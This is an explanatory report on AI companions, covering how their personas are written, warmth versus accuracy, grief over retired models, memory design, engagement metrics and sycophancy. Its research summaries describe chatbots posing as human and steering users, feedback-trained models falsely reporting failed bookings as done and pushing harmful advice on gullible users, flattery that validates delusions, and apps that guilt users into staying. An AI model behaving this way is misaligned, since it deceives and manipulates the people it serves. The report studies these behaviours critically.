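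Written instructions do much of the rest, and Day is a useful example because its makers published theirs. The prompt told the model to keep a consistent character, refer to past conversations, write casually like a friend and be curious about the participant's life. It also told the model to pose as a human. Before each session, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro spent half a minute or so reading the whole chat history. It then wrote a psychological profile of the participant, some advice on how to talk to them, a list of relevant memories and a set of goals for the conversation. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the actual replies, and it received all this text again with every message. Day therefore seemed to be one steady personality although two companies' models produced it. The character held together because the instructions and the notes did. (The next section deals with what such notes do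 to a relationship.)

ChatGPT now lets users choose a base style, such as Friendly, and adjust its warmth and enthusiasm separately. Companion apps often add a voice and an avatar, which Fraser and colleagues say strengthen the impression of a social presence. That seems likely, but in the OpenAI and MIT trial, people assigned to a voice became no more dependent than people assigned to text.

### What warmth does to accuracy

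Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether making a model friendlier changes more than its manner. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies to sound warmer while keeping the content the same. Then they trained five models, ranging from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and compared each model's answers to factual questions with those of its original version.

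The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on all four tests. The increase was 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average was 7.4 points, which is smaller than the 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user also mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief. In the paper's example, a sad user says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathizes and agrees. People often tell a companion that they are sad while also sharing a conclusion about their marriage or health.

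Training can damage a model regardless of the tone it teaches, so the researchers trained three of the larger models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. The warm models, except the smallest, also did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics.

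Shi, Mehreen and colleagues disputed that conclusion in their October 2026 paper, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the training set at about ten times the original size and added a version with unaltered replies. Three small models trained on the unaltered replies got worse by about as much as models trained on warm replies, and sometimes by more. On the misconceptions test, Llama lost 9 points either way. Shi and colleagues attributed most of the decline to training on casual, multi-turn chat and then testing on exam-like questions.

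This is a good argument about small models, which seem to get worse after almost any retraining. Ibrahim and colleagues did not run their cold comparison on their smallest model, so it could well have got worse because of the retraining itself. But the argument doesn't explain why the larger models kept their accuracy after cold training and lost it after warm training.

Some of the newer paper's results also suggest that tone matters. Shi and colleagues built a second training set from tasks resembling the tests, and had GPT-4o answer the same prompts in two ways: warmly throughout, or in a tone that suited the subject. They then measured honesty, meaning whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked neutrally. Training on the uniformly warm answers lowered the three models' honesty scores by 23, 9 and 13 points. Training on the answers whose tone suited the subject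 raised one score by 20 points and lowered the others by 8 and 6. Instructing GPT-4o mini to be warm, without retraining it, lowered its trivia score from 73% to 62%, but the same instruction greatly improved Llama's mathematics.

An instruction to be warm about feelings and direct about facts preserved GPT-4o mini's trivia score. It therefore seems possible to build a companion that is kind and accurate, but a developer who makes it warmer about everything and runs only standard tests could easily miss a loss of accuracy. Neither group tested a commercial companion.

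### Whose agenda?

Eleven of the 22 people who talked to Day said it sometimes seemed to have an agenda of its own. It did have one, which the researchers had written into its instructions. For part of the summer, the instructions made Day dig into one topic and resist attempts to change the subject. For the rest, they made it follow the user's lead and jump from topic to topic. Most participants talked to both versions without being told.

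The digging version seemed caring or pushy, depending on the person and their mood. One woman said the questions came so fast she had no time to catch her breath. Twelve participants acted on Day's suggestions, including one who took his girlfriend to a bookstore.

At the end, the researchers showed each participant the profile, goals and instructions behind the conversations. One participant now saw Day as "the mastermind of our conversation". Another didn't care, reasoning that nobody needs to know how a vacuum cleaner works to use one. Half of the participants looked back at moments when Day had seemed to learn or take a hint and realised that it had often only been following its strategy. Yet people still said that Day "wanted depth" or had "decided to move on", and 16 still thought it had adapted to them in a way that mattered.

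Yun and colleagues recruited participants through acquaintances and paid them; their average age was 24. Unlike most commercial companions, Day also claimed to be human, although the consent form had said it was a chatbot that would imitate a human. The study is too small to estimate how many users of Replika or ChatGPT sense an agenda, but it shows that people can feel steered, and even follow the steering, without being able to tell who is steering them or why. In a commercial product, the company writes the instructions and may have something to sell. Fraser and colleagues call the resulting power "control through intimacy".

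### When the company changes the companion

Companies have tested these bonds on a very large scale, without meaning to, by changing or replacing companions that people were used to.

Early in 2023, after a ban by Italy's data protection authority, Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika. Certain words now triggered scripted refusals. A researcher quoted in Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?* described their tone as corporate-sounding and sometimes legal. Users felt that their companions' personalities had changed. They described them as "lobotomized", and some compared the change to a death. Some of the 29 people in a study of romantic relationships with Replikas described emotional breakdowns after the update, The Debrief reports. In late March, Luka let users who had joined before February go back to the earlier version.

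De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues found in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) that active users felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn it more than any other technology they used. Active users like the app enough to keep using it, so the result is weak evidence about everyone who tries it.

Replika's users had chosen an app for companionship, but GPT-4o was a general assistant. It had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Protests began within hours under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days.

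Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are the most upset, so these percentages can't be generalised to all ChatGPT users. Many posts treated the model as irreplaceable. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one user wrote about a companion who had kept his name and whose chat window looked exactly as before.

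Restored access to GPT-4o wasn't quite the same as before either. In late September an OpenAI executive confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models mid-conversation when the subject became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had picked. Users who valued GPT-4o for comfort could therefore lose it just when they wanted comfort. Wu analysed 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that people were protesting about such changes as well as about access to the model itself.

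On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, and that newer models now offered the warmth people had asked for. Fortune (2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The actual number may have been several times higher, given the size of ChatGPT's weekly audience.

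*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested whether two newer OpenAI models were really colder than GPT-4o. All three models went through 14 scripted conversations about grief, panic, loneliness and similar troubles, five times each, and an AI judge scored their replies from 1 to 10. Empathy scores were practically identical, at 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.80 and 8.83 for the newer models. GPT-5 mini was better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) and somewhat worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70). In a conversation with a child who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 for crisis detection in the early turns, when the child first mentioned it.

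If the scores are right, many users were mourning something other than empathy. But the scripted user had no named companion and no shared history with any of the three models, and an AI judge may miss changes in a tone that people had grown used to. The test also used GPT-5 mini, not the full GPT-5 that the first protesters were complaining about. The results don't show that users imagined the change, but they fit the idea that people were attached to a particular character, which an equally sympathetic stranger could not replace.

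Where users believe the character lives seems to affect how they cope with losing it. When a smaller app called Soulmate shut down, some users tried to rebuild their companions on other services, while others grieved as if for a death. Lai found that GPT-4o's users, many of whom saw the companion and the model as the same thing, rarely talked about moving. An MIT Media Lab study of five online communities, summarised in the forum post *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, found that distress depended less on the technical change than on what users thought had happened to the companion.

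OpenAI has since made some changes more gradual for paying users. When it replaced ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, they could keep the previous one for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal*, while everyone else got the new character immediately.

### Knowing that it is a machine

The GPT-4o protests are hard to reconcile with the common objection that users know they are talking to a machine, so the bond must be either a delusion or a game. Some users probably are deluded, but the protesters were asking for a language model by its version number, and the one who wrote "He's not just LLM, code to me" clearly knew the companion was software.

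Fraser and colleagues conclude from earlier research that users typically know a companion is artificial and become emotionally involved anyway. The theories above predict this, because if social reactions to language are automatic, knowing that a companion is artificial won't prevent them, just as knowing how a film was made doesn't stop people crying at it. Weizenbaum's secretary knew ELIZA was a program because she had watched him build it. The people who confided in Day because it couldn't gossip were relying on its being a machine.

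The bond is more than a game that people can stop playing without minding. Many people in Kirk and colleagues' trial chose to stay and say goodbye to a model they knew was software.

Knowledge still makes some difference. Several participants trusted Day less when it pretended to eat lunch, and some were disenchanted after seeing its instructions. One man said he would rather not have known, because from then on he would be "constantly thinking about it". He had known all month that Day was an AI without this threatening the experience, but learning the details of how it worked did threaten it.

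## Memory: what is kept and what it does to the relationship

Day could behave like one consistent friend for a month because one model repeatedly reread the chat history and wrote notes for another. Most companions rely on a similar memory store, so what they seem to know about a user depends on what the software saves and which records it retrieves.

### How a record is written and found again

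CareCall is a South Korean chatbot that phones socially isolated people once a week. After each call, a language model summarises what the person said about five topics: health, meals, sleep, pets and the places they visit. Other software compares the summary with the sentences already stored and updates them. For example, if someone says their treatment for leg pain is over, the software removes the record about visiting the clinic. On later calls, the stored sentences go into the model's input, so the chatbot can ask "How is your leg feeling?"

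In CareCall, a model writes every record. In other systems, users do some of this work. They may edit a list of facts or, like some of the women Feng and colleagues interviewed, add whole memory files.

A weekly call of two or three minutes doesn't produce much to remember. Someone who talks to a companion every night for a year produces far more than a model can use well at once, so the software has to choose. The best-known rule for choosing comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues filled a small simulated town with 25 characters run by a language model. Whenever a character had to act, the software scored all of its memories:

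score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency starts at 1 and falls by 0.5% for every hour since the software last retrieved the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives when it creates the memory, with brushing teeth given in the prompt as an example of a 1 and a break-up as an example of a 10. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the software takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is higher for texts about similar things. The software rescales each measure so that the lowest value in the whole store becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The formula allows a different weight for each measure, but the researchers set all three to 1. The top-scoring memories go into the prompt until it is full.

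Suppose the woman who booked a table for herself and Ana asks her companion what she might do on a dull evening. The prompt has room for only one of two remaining records. Ten days ago, after a row with her boyfriend Tom, she said she was scared he would leave her, and the model rated this 9. Two days ago she mentioned that she had started a pottery class, and the model rated this 2. Neither record has been retrieved since. Assume that her store is large, with ratings from 1 to 10 and recency values from almost 0 to 1, and that the class is closer in meaning to her question than the row is.

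| | The row with Tom | The pottery class |
|---|---|---|
| Recency | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| Importance | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Relevance | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Score | 1.69 | 1.60 |

The pottery class is more recent and more relevant, but the system retrieves the row instead. This gives the row an advantage next time, because recency is measured from the last retrieval, not from the event. If she asks the same question the following evening, the row scores 2.28 and the class 1.51. The system can therefore keep retrieving an intense moment after the person has stopped thinking about it.

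The rule was meant for characters in a game, but *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memory systems still use it. It is harder to find out how much weight a commercial companion gives to a user's bad night. Products differ visibly in what their memory draws on and who gets it. Muse reportedly uses social media profiles as well as conversations, for example, while Replika reserves full memory for paying users.

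### What she said and what the system concluded

The characters in *Generative Agents* also had "reflections", which were general conclusions the model drew from separate memories. For example, it concluded from notes about a student's long hours of work that he was highly dedicated to his research. The model wrote reflections whenever the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. The system stored them in the same list as other memories and used the same rule to choose which to retrieve.

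Reflections made the characters more believable. When the researchers asked one character, a student, whom he would most like to spend an hour with, the version without reflections picked the neighbour he passed most often, while the version with reflections picked someone who shared his passion for research.

A companion could take the same step and turn the row with Tom into "she is afraid of being left". A record of what she said would read more like "on 3 March, after a row, she said she was scared that Tom would leave her". She can check that record against the chat, and it stays true as an account of the evening even if she and Tom later marry. The conclusion may be right about her, or it may mistake her reaction to an unreliable boyfriend for a general fear. She can't check it against the chat because she never said it. It also leaves out Tom, the row and the date, so the companion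 may apply it when Ana cancels dinner, and comfort her about abandonment when she only wanted to complain about losing the deposit.

Users notice such conclusions. In *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed eight people about times when a companion had remembered or forgotten something. One said the companion treated them as introverted in every situation, though they were sometimes outgoing. Another often confided in a companion, which concluded that it should listen rather than give guidance. "I do not need him to be a listener," this user objected. Companions may be especially prone to drawing such conclusions, since the open-source ones that Feng and colleagues examined stored inferences about the user more often than the assistants did.

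*Relic and Gumi* (Verì, 2026) proposes a strict alternative. Gumi is a companion with a background and routines of her own, and Relic is the software that governs her. Gumi may keep only words that the user has confirmed. If a user says they are moving too fast and have barely slept, Gumi asks whether to keep those two phrases in mind. If the user agrees, Relic stores them with an expiry date and a limit on how often Gumi may bring them up. By default, she follows up once and then drops the subject. If she says "accelerated" and the user replies "not accelerated, just happy", the correction replaces the old wording. Relic may add plain tags such as "low sleep" for grouping, but never "mania" or "depression".

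The rule limits what Gumi may recall, but the system can hold more. Verì designed Relic for research, and the researchers get separate warnings about matters such as growing dependency. They also have a profile of each user, which can include entries such as "attachment anxiety". So Relic could hold something very like "she is afraid of being left" about a user where Gumi can't quote it. A warning can still affect Gumi's behaviour, for instance by making her write less often.

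Verì and one other person tried the system for about a month. The trial was not designed to test the memory functions, and neither person asked Gumi to correct or forget anything. The design is thoughtful, but nobody has yet shown that people will put up with being asked for confirmation, or that the two kinds of record stay separate.

### What "forget" removes

If the woman tells her companion to forget her argument with Tom, the program may delete the record, or the model may only note that she doesn't want to discuss it. In the second case, the record can still end up in the prompt, and only an instruction keeps the argument out of the reply. The difference matters because, as Guo and colleagues point out, a model can draw on anything in its prompt, including things it has been told to ignore.

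Even a real deletion may remove only one copy of a record. If the original conversation remains, a later summary can recreate the record. Conclusions drawn from it, such as "she is afraid of being left", may also survive unless the developer has linked them to the deleted record. In Relic, Gumi can no longer retrieve forgotten words, but an entry remains in an audit log. Verì specifies that a deletion should carry through the rest of the system but has not verified this end to end.

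Users tend to think a companion's memory is better than it is. Liao and Cho (2026), in *AI Never Forgets*, interviewed 20 ChatGPT users, who thought that its memory, unlike a person's, did not forget, was detailed and accurate, and had no emotions. But a system that retrieves only the top-scoring records will overlook most of what it has stored. It can also get things wrong. One of the people Guo and colleagues interviewed had to tell a companion that a romantic episode it "remembered" about a character had never happened. The provider's servers may still keep records that the companion fails to retrieve.

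### Being remembered and opening up

CareCall had no memory of earlier calls until September 2022, so researchers could compare the two versions in real use. They analysed 1,252 calls from the first ten weeks of service, covering 66 people with the memory version and 81 people in other districts without it. People gave details about a health problem in 59% of calls with memory and 27% of calls without it. For medical care, the figures were 32% and 13%. Each additional question based on a memory was associated with about 8% more detail per call.

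The transcripts suggest why. One man using the version without memory said in his first call that he'd had back surgery and had chronic leg pain. In later weeks the chatbot kept asking whether he had discomfort anywhere, and he kept replying that his back and legs hurt. Another man told the version with memory about his insomnia. When it asked about this on the third call, he said he had been taking sleeping pills for more than 30 years because of trauma from an injury.

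Not all of this difference comes from memory. People were not randomly assigned to the two versions, and the developers had given the memory version extra training on example conversations that followed up on health. The researchers also left out 27 people whom the chatbot had never asked a question based on a memory. The chatbot can only remember what a person has mentioned, so this probably removed some of the quieter people from the memory group. People with the memory version also said less about some other subjects. For example, they gave details of physical activity in 12% of calls, against 22% without memory, perhaps because calls ended after 15 exchanges and health took up more of them. Memory seems to have steered people towards the subjects the designers cared about as well as encouraging them to talk. Local officials monitored the recordings, so they also had access to the extra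 information people disclosed.

Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, had 24 students rate ten daily five-minute conversations with a voice agent on scales from 1 to 7. When a student's rating of the agent's memory was one point higher, their comfort with personal subjects was about 0.17 points higher in the next session. Greater comfort was associated with more enjoyment. A pleasant, natural conversation made that day's session more fun but had no detectable effect on the next.

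Every student had the agent with memory, so the study can't show what would have happened without it. The memory score also averaged answers to two questions, whether the agent remembered past conversations and whether it understood the student, and the second is close to asking about the relationship itself. Enjoying one session predicted feeling remembered in the next (0.34 points) more strongly than feeling remembered predicted later comfort, so people who like an agent may be quicker to feel that it remembers them. A single lapse changed one student's mind. After the agent forgot the name of the student's cat, the student gave up on a relationship and treated the sessions "more as speaking practice".

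Memory improves the impression a machine makes. Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues (2026), in *Not Forgotten*, gave a talking robot head a memory of past interactions. People found it more sociable by 0.60 standard deviations, with similar gains in warmth and trustworthiness, and no more disturbing. But people can find a robot warm without becoming attached to it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, access to earlier conversations had little effect on attachment, though four weeks of short chats may not build up much history. For now, the evidence that memory helps people say more is stronger than the evidence that memory alone deepens a bond.

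Users can benefit from telling a companion more about themselves. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on AI mental health support, cites a finding by Zaman and Hoque that the context a chatbot accumulates can make its health advice more effective, particularly for women in places with struggling health systems and long waits. Memory also means that users need to explain something painful, such as a bereavement, only once, and that support during a bad period can resume where it left off.

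### Accurate memories at the wrong moment

Interviewees in Guo and colleagues' study liked a companion to remember things when it was following up on something they had been doing. One praised a companion for asking whether the last batch of jasmine had dried yet. But the same person was happily singing karaoke when a companion asked "are you okay?", two days after a low mood. Another asked for something iced and was reminded not to have cold drinks, based on an old preference. A third did not want the system to keep a passing mood at all, but said that if it had to, "one week is enough".

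All of these memories could have been correct. The scoring rule doesn't help much because it has no term for whether a subject is closed or whether the user would welcome it now. So the researchers wrote a set of instructions, called Reconsider, that makes a model check each record before using it. The model checks whether the record is still true and about the right person, whether the user has allowed this use, and whether it would add anything. It also checks whether there is a reason to use the record now and whether the record supports the conclusion it is about to draw. The model then ignores the record, lets it shape the reply without mentioning it, mentions it, or asks the user first.

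They tested Reconsider with five models on 80 invented situations. In one, a user who had been anxious about an exam wanted to celebrate finishing it. Without the instructions, a model suggested setting aside the sleeplessness and the worries about failing, which brought them up again. With the instructions, it congratulated the user and suggested a good meal or a film. One AI judge preferred the Reconsider replies in 37% of comparisons and the ordinary replies in 21%. A second preferred the Reconsider replies in 51% and the ordinary replies in 28%. The rest were ties, and no users judged the replies. For the GPT and Claude models, the results were too uncertain to show an improvement. A follow-up test suggested that much of the gain came from general advice about conversation in the prompt rather than from the memory checks.

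### Memory and agreement

A companion with access to its user's opinions can also agree with them more easily. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and compared how models answered with and without this context. Over-agreement increased most when the model received a memory profile of the user. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced, the increase was 45%. Models also reflected a user's views more, but only if they could infer those views from the context.

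Some models became more agreeable even when the added text had nothing to do with the user, so part of the effect may come from the length of the prompt. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) helps separate the effect of length from that of memory. It compares models that read the earlier chat with models that use a memory system, across three such systems and five models. The memory systems led to more sycophancy, defined here as moving away from the correct answer, and much of the increase arose when the software extracted records from the chat. One plausible reason is that a summary keeps the user's opinion without the doubts around it. A long, wavering conversation about Tom may be stored only as "she thinks Tom is selfish", and the model then starts from that record the next time she asks whether she was unfair to him.

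Neither study tested a commercial companion. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model to be warm makes it more likely to endorse a user's mistaken beliefs, so a warm companion with a profile of its user could have both problems.

### What it costs to leave

A switching cost is whatever a customer loses by changing supplier. A rival companion can match the price and features, but it can't offer two years of shared history. Chen and colleagues interviewed 52 people with an emotional bond to an AI, and 33 described reacting badly when it was unavailable or lost its memory. Some described losing their history in a reset as a kind of grief.

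*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, September 2026) describes how this gives the provider a hold over the user. The researchers gathered Reddit posts about AI companions, used a language model to pick out those that teenagers had probably written, and sorted 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts into themes. One theme, found in 584 posts, was that emotional attachment had become dependence on a company's technology and prices. One user kept renewing a subscription because losing access felt unbearable. Another copied old conversations into a new account to continue with the same characters. A third used an AI coding tool to build a replacement for the whole platform during an outage. Some users had lost chats they thought they had only hidden, and others suspected that the company was keeping chats they wanted deleted.

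The researchers did not verify anyone's age, and people who post about a problem are more likely to have one, so the study can't show how common these experiences are. It also can't show that memory caused them. Its argument is that a companion feels like a relationship partly because it has a past, and that the user builds much of that past by confiding, correcting mistakes and reminding the companion of what it forgot. But the company controls the records, the model and access to both, so it can raise the price of something the user helped to make and can't get elsewhere, or change it without asking.

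Namvarpour and colleagues conclude that users should be able to see, correct and delete the memories the system has stored, and export them to another service. Users should also be able to pause the companion without losing anything, reset part of the relationship, and choose which memories pass to a new model. The researchers want the software around the model to enforce these choices and record why it kept each memory.

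The case for letting people see and correct their records is strong whatever one thinks about attachment, because a false record can spoil a restaurant booking as easily as a friendship with a companion. Letting people take their records to another service is less certain to work. One user in the study said they could recreate a character elsewhere but it would not feel like the same companion, and the GPT-4o user who mourned Rui did so despite still having Rui's name and the old chat window. An exported file carries facts, but a companion's manner comes largely from the model. Exporting would still spare people from telling their story again, and it might make them less willing to pay whatever a service charges to stay.

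Portability is also more useful to someone who wants a different companion than to someone who would be better off without one. The researchers acknowledge that owning the memories might strengthen attachment or make a loss feel more personal, and they call for studies that compare user-controlled memory with platform-controlled memory. Moving records can also pass on other people's secrets without their consent. If the woman moved hers to a new service, Ana's diet and the row with Tom would go too.

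## Engagement metrics and what optimising them does

A companion's provider knows when a user opened the app, how long she talked and whether her card payment went through, but rarely whether she has stopped phoning her sister. It uses usage and payment records like these to decide how the companion will behave next.

### What companies count

The most familiar engagement metric is daily active users, the number of different people who use a product on a given day. Session length is how long one visit lasts, though for a chatbot it often means the number of messages the user sends before stopping. Messages per user is the total each user sends over a day or a week. Retention is the share of new users who still use the product after a set time. Day-30 retention usually counts only people who use the product on the thirtieth day after they began, so it excludes someone who came on days 29 and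 31 but not day 30. Conversion is the share of free users who start paying, and churn is the share of customers who leave in a given period.

These numbers can move in opposite directions. A companion that settles a worry in five minutes has short sessions but may keep its users for years. None of them shows why somebody stayed. On a dashboard, the widower from the earlier example would look the same as a man who talks to his companion every night because he has no friends left.

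Companies use metrics to shape a companion in two ways. They can run an A/B test, which gives each of two versions to a randomly chosen group of users, and keep the version with the better metrics. They can also train the model on signs that users approve of a reply or carry on talking.

In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) give an unusually full account of how Meta uses engagement metrics. They worked on the model behind the characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each new version typically went to about 10% of traffic for a week while another 10% kept the old one. The team then compared the two groups on breadth and depth. Breadth is the share of the test's time periods in which a user engaged at all, averaged over everyone in the group. Depth is the total engagement per person, counting only people who engaged. If the average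 user talked to characters on 2 days out of 7 with the old model and 2.1 with the new one, breadth would have risen by 5%.

Seven of the eight versions that Meta released between August 2024 and April 2025 improved on their predecessors. The best raised engagement breadth by 8.8%, and another raised engagement depth by more than 18%. These are large gains for a single change to a product that millions of people use, but a one-week test can't show whether they last.

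### An invented test

Suppose a company wants its companion app to end conversations more warmly. Version A answers a goodbye with a goodbye. Version B answers with a reason to stay, such as a story it says it has been meaning to tell. The company gives each version to 10,000 users for two weeks and sends a short survey to some of them. In each group, 500 people respond. All the figures are made up.

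| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Average session | 20 minutes | 21.5 minutes |
| Messages per session | 30 | 33 |
| Users who came back on day 14 | 40% | 42% |
| Free users who started paying | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| Surveyed users who were glad of the time they spent | 71% | 64% |

Half of all sessions include a goodbye, and version B makes those sessions three minutes longer. At ten sessions per user, that adds 2,500 hours of conversation, all of which the dashboard counts as a gain. The differences in return visits and satisfaction are probably not due to chance, though the difference in payments could easily be.

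People can come back more often even when they are less satisfied. Some want to hear the end of the story, and others are annoyed but haven't got round to leaving. If they leave in the fourth month, the test will have ended long before. The team releases whichever version improves sessions and retention, so it releases version B. That version then becomes the baseline for the next test, so later comparisons won't show what users lost when version A disappeared.

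Nobody on this team set out to manipulate anyone. A team that gave the survey a veto would have kept version A.

### Training on approval

The second route has a documented history in companion apps. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research, the company behind the companion app Chai, made its chatbot more engaging. The company had millions of partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot, and knew what the user did next. It used this data to train a second, much smaller model, called a reward model, to predict how well a reply would do. The company left the chatbot itself unchanged. Whenever a user wrote something, the chatbot drafted four replies, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest.

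The company then compared three reward models over 30 days, each trained to predict something different. The table shows the change relative to the same chatbot with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user will carry on talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

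Choosing replies that kept people talking produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Choosing replies that people didn't want replaced barely lengthened conversations but brought back many more users than the first method. The margins of error on retention were about 4.5 points either way. A company that wants users to come back next month therefore has a commercial reason not to optimise for long conversations. But Irvine and colleagues assumed that captivating replies were good ones, and they didn't examine whether returning users were better off.

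Meta's process also changes the chatbot itself. The main reward comes from paid annotators, who compare pairs of replies and choose the more engaging one. The team also trained models to predict what users would do, such as continuing within ten minutes or giving a thumbs-up. It decided that these predictions were unsafe to optimise directly and used them only to help select training examples. People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common, so a model trained on thumbs-ups learns to flatter.

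Version 12 still went wrong. The reward model scored it above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, but engagement breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The new version also used far too many emojis. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had optimised too hard for an imperfect prediction, and they capped the reward model's preference rate at 65% for later versions. They discovered the problem because engagement fell. The evaluations they describe cover safety, unnecessary refusals, tone and how well a character follows its description, but not users' wellbeing, so a version that raised engagement and left people lonelier could have passed.

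### What a model can learn from a thumbs-up

Flattery is a mild result of training on approval. To find out how far a model might go, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024) trained small open models on ratings from users simulated by another language model. They repeatedly trained the chatbot towards highly rated conversations and away from badly rated ones. They started from a version of Llama 3 that already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of the test situations.

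In one setting, users talked about problems such as drug use and rewarded the chatbot for supporting what they wanted to do. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging these users. The researchers then made the setting more realistic: only some users rewarded bad advice, and they were described as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The researchers report that this result did not depend on telling the chatbot who was gullible.

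In another setting, the chatbot had a booking tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the error, and they gave bad ratings when the chatbot admitted to it. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the lying stopped, but the chatbot began to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. Mixing in ordinary safety training data, even as three quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harmful advice in the first setting, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which had mostly failed to detect the problem.

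No real person took part, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble, so the experiment can't measure how often commercial models do this. But it shows that a model can find a small group of exploitable users without anyone intending it to, and that an average over all users would hide the result. Real companions also have more information about their users than the models in this experiment had. A model has no history with a paid annotator, but a companion with a memory store may hold a year of messages in which a user describes what makes her feel guilty.

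*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the milder problem mathematically. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a reward model to people's choices between replies, then trains the chatbot to score well on it, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In the standard version, the ideal chatbot's probability of giving each reply is the original probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, where r is the reply's reward and β is the strength of the penalty.

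Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees 10% of the time and corrects the user 90% of the time. Raters slightly prefer agreement, so agreeing earns 0.5 more reward than correcting. With β at 0.5, the trained model agrees 23% of the time. With β at 0.25, it agrees 45% of the time, because the developer has optimised harder for the same rater preference.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

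OpenAI ran into this problem with a product that hundreds of millions of people used. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

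In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account, it explained that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish a test that removed one change at a time, so we don't know how much the ratings contributed.

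OpenAI's standard tests of the update had good results, though none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but users in an A/B test liked it, and the company sided with the users. The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured user approval, which the model had learned to win.

New York Times reporting adds a commercial motive. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of ChatGPT's success. The version that won the A/B test, known inside the company as HH, brought people back more often. varunprajan's *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience* quotes the original Times passage, which cites four employees. In its own post, OpenAI says only that it looks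 at ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns" in its A/B tests. Afterwards the company promised to hold back a release over concerns about a model's behaviour even when the A/B results were good.

### Goodbyes

People often say goodbye to a chatbot, which signals that they are about to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 11% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chatbot records, and in more than half of some of the longest conversations.

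The researchers then tested how six companion apps responded to a goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app. PolyBuzz tried to keep the user from leaving in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The often-quoted average of 37% excludes Flourish.

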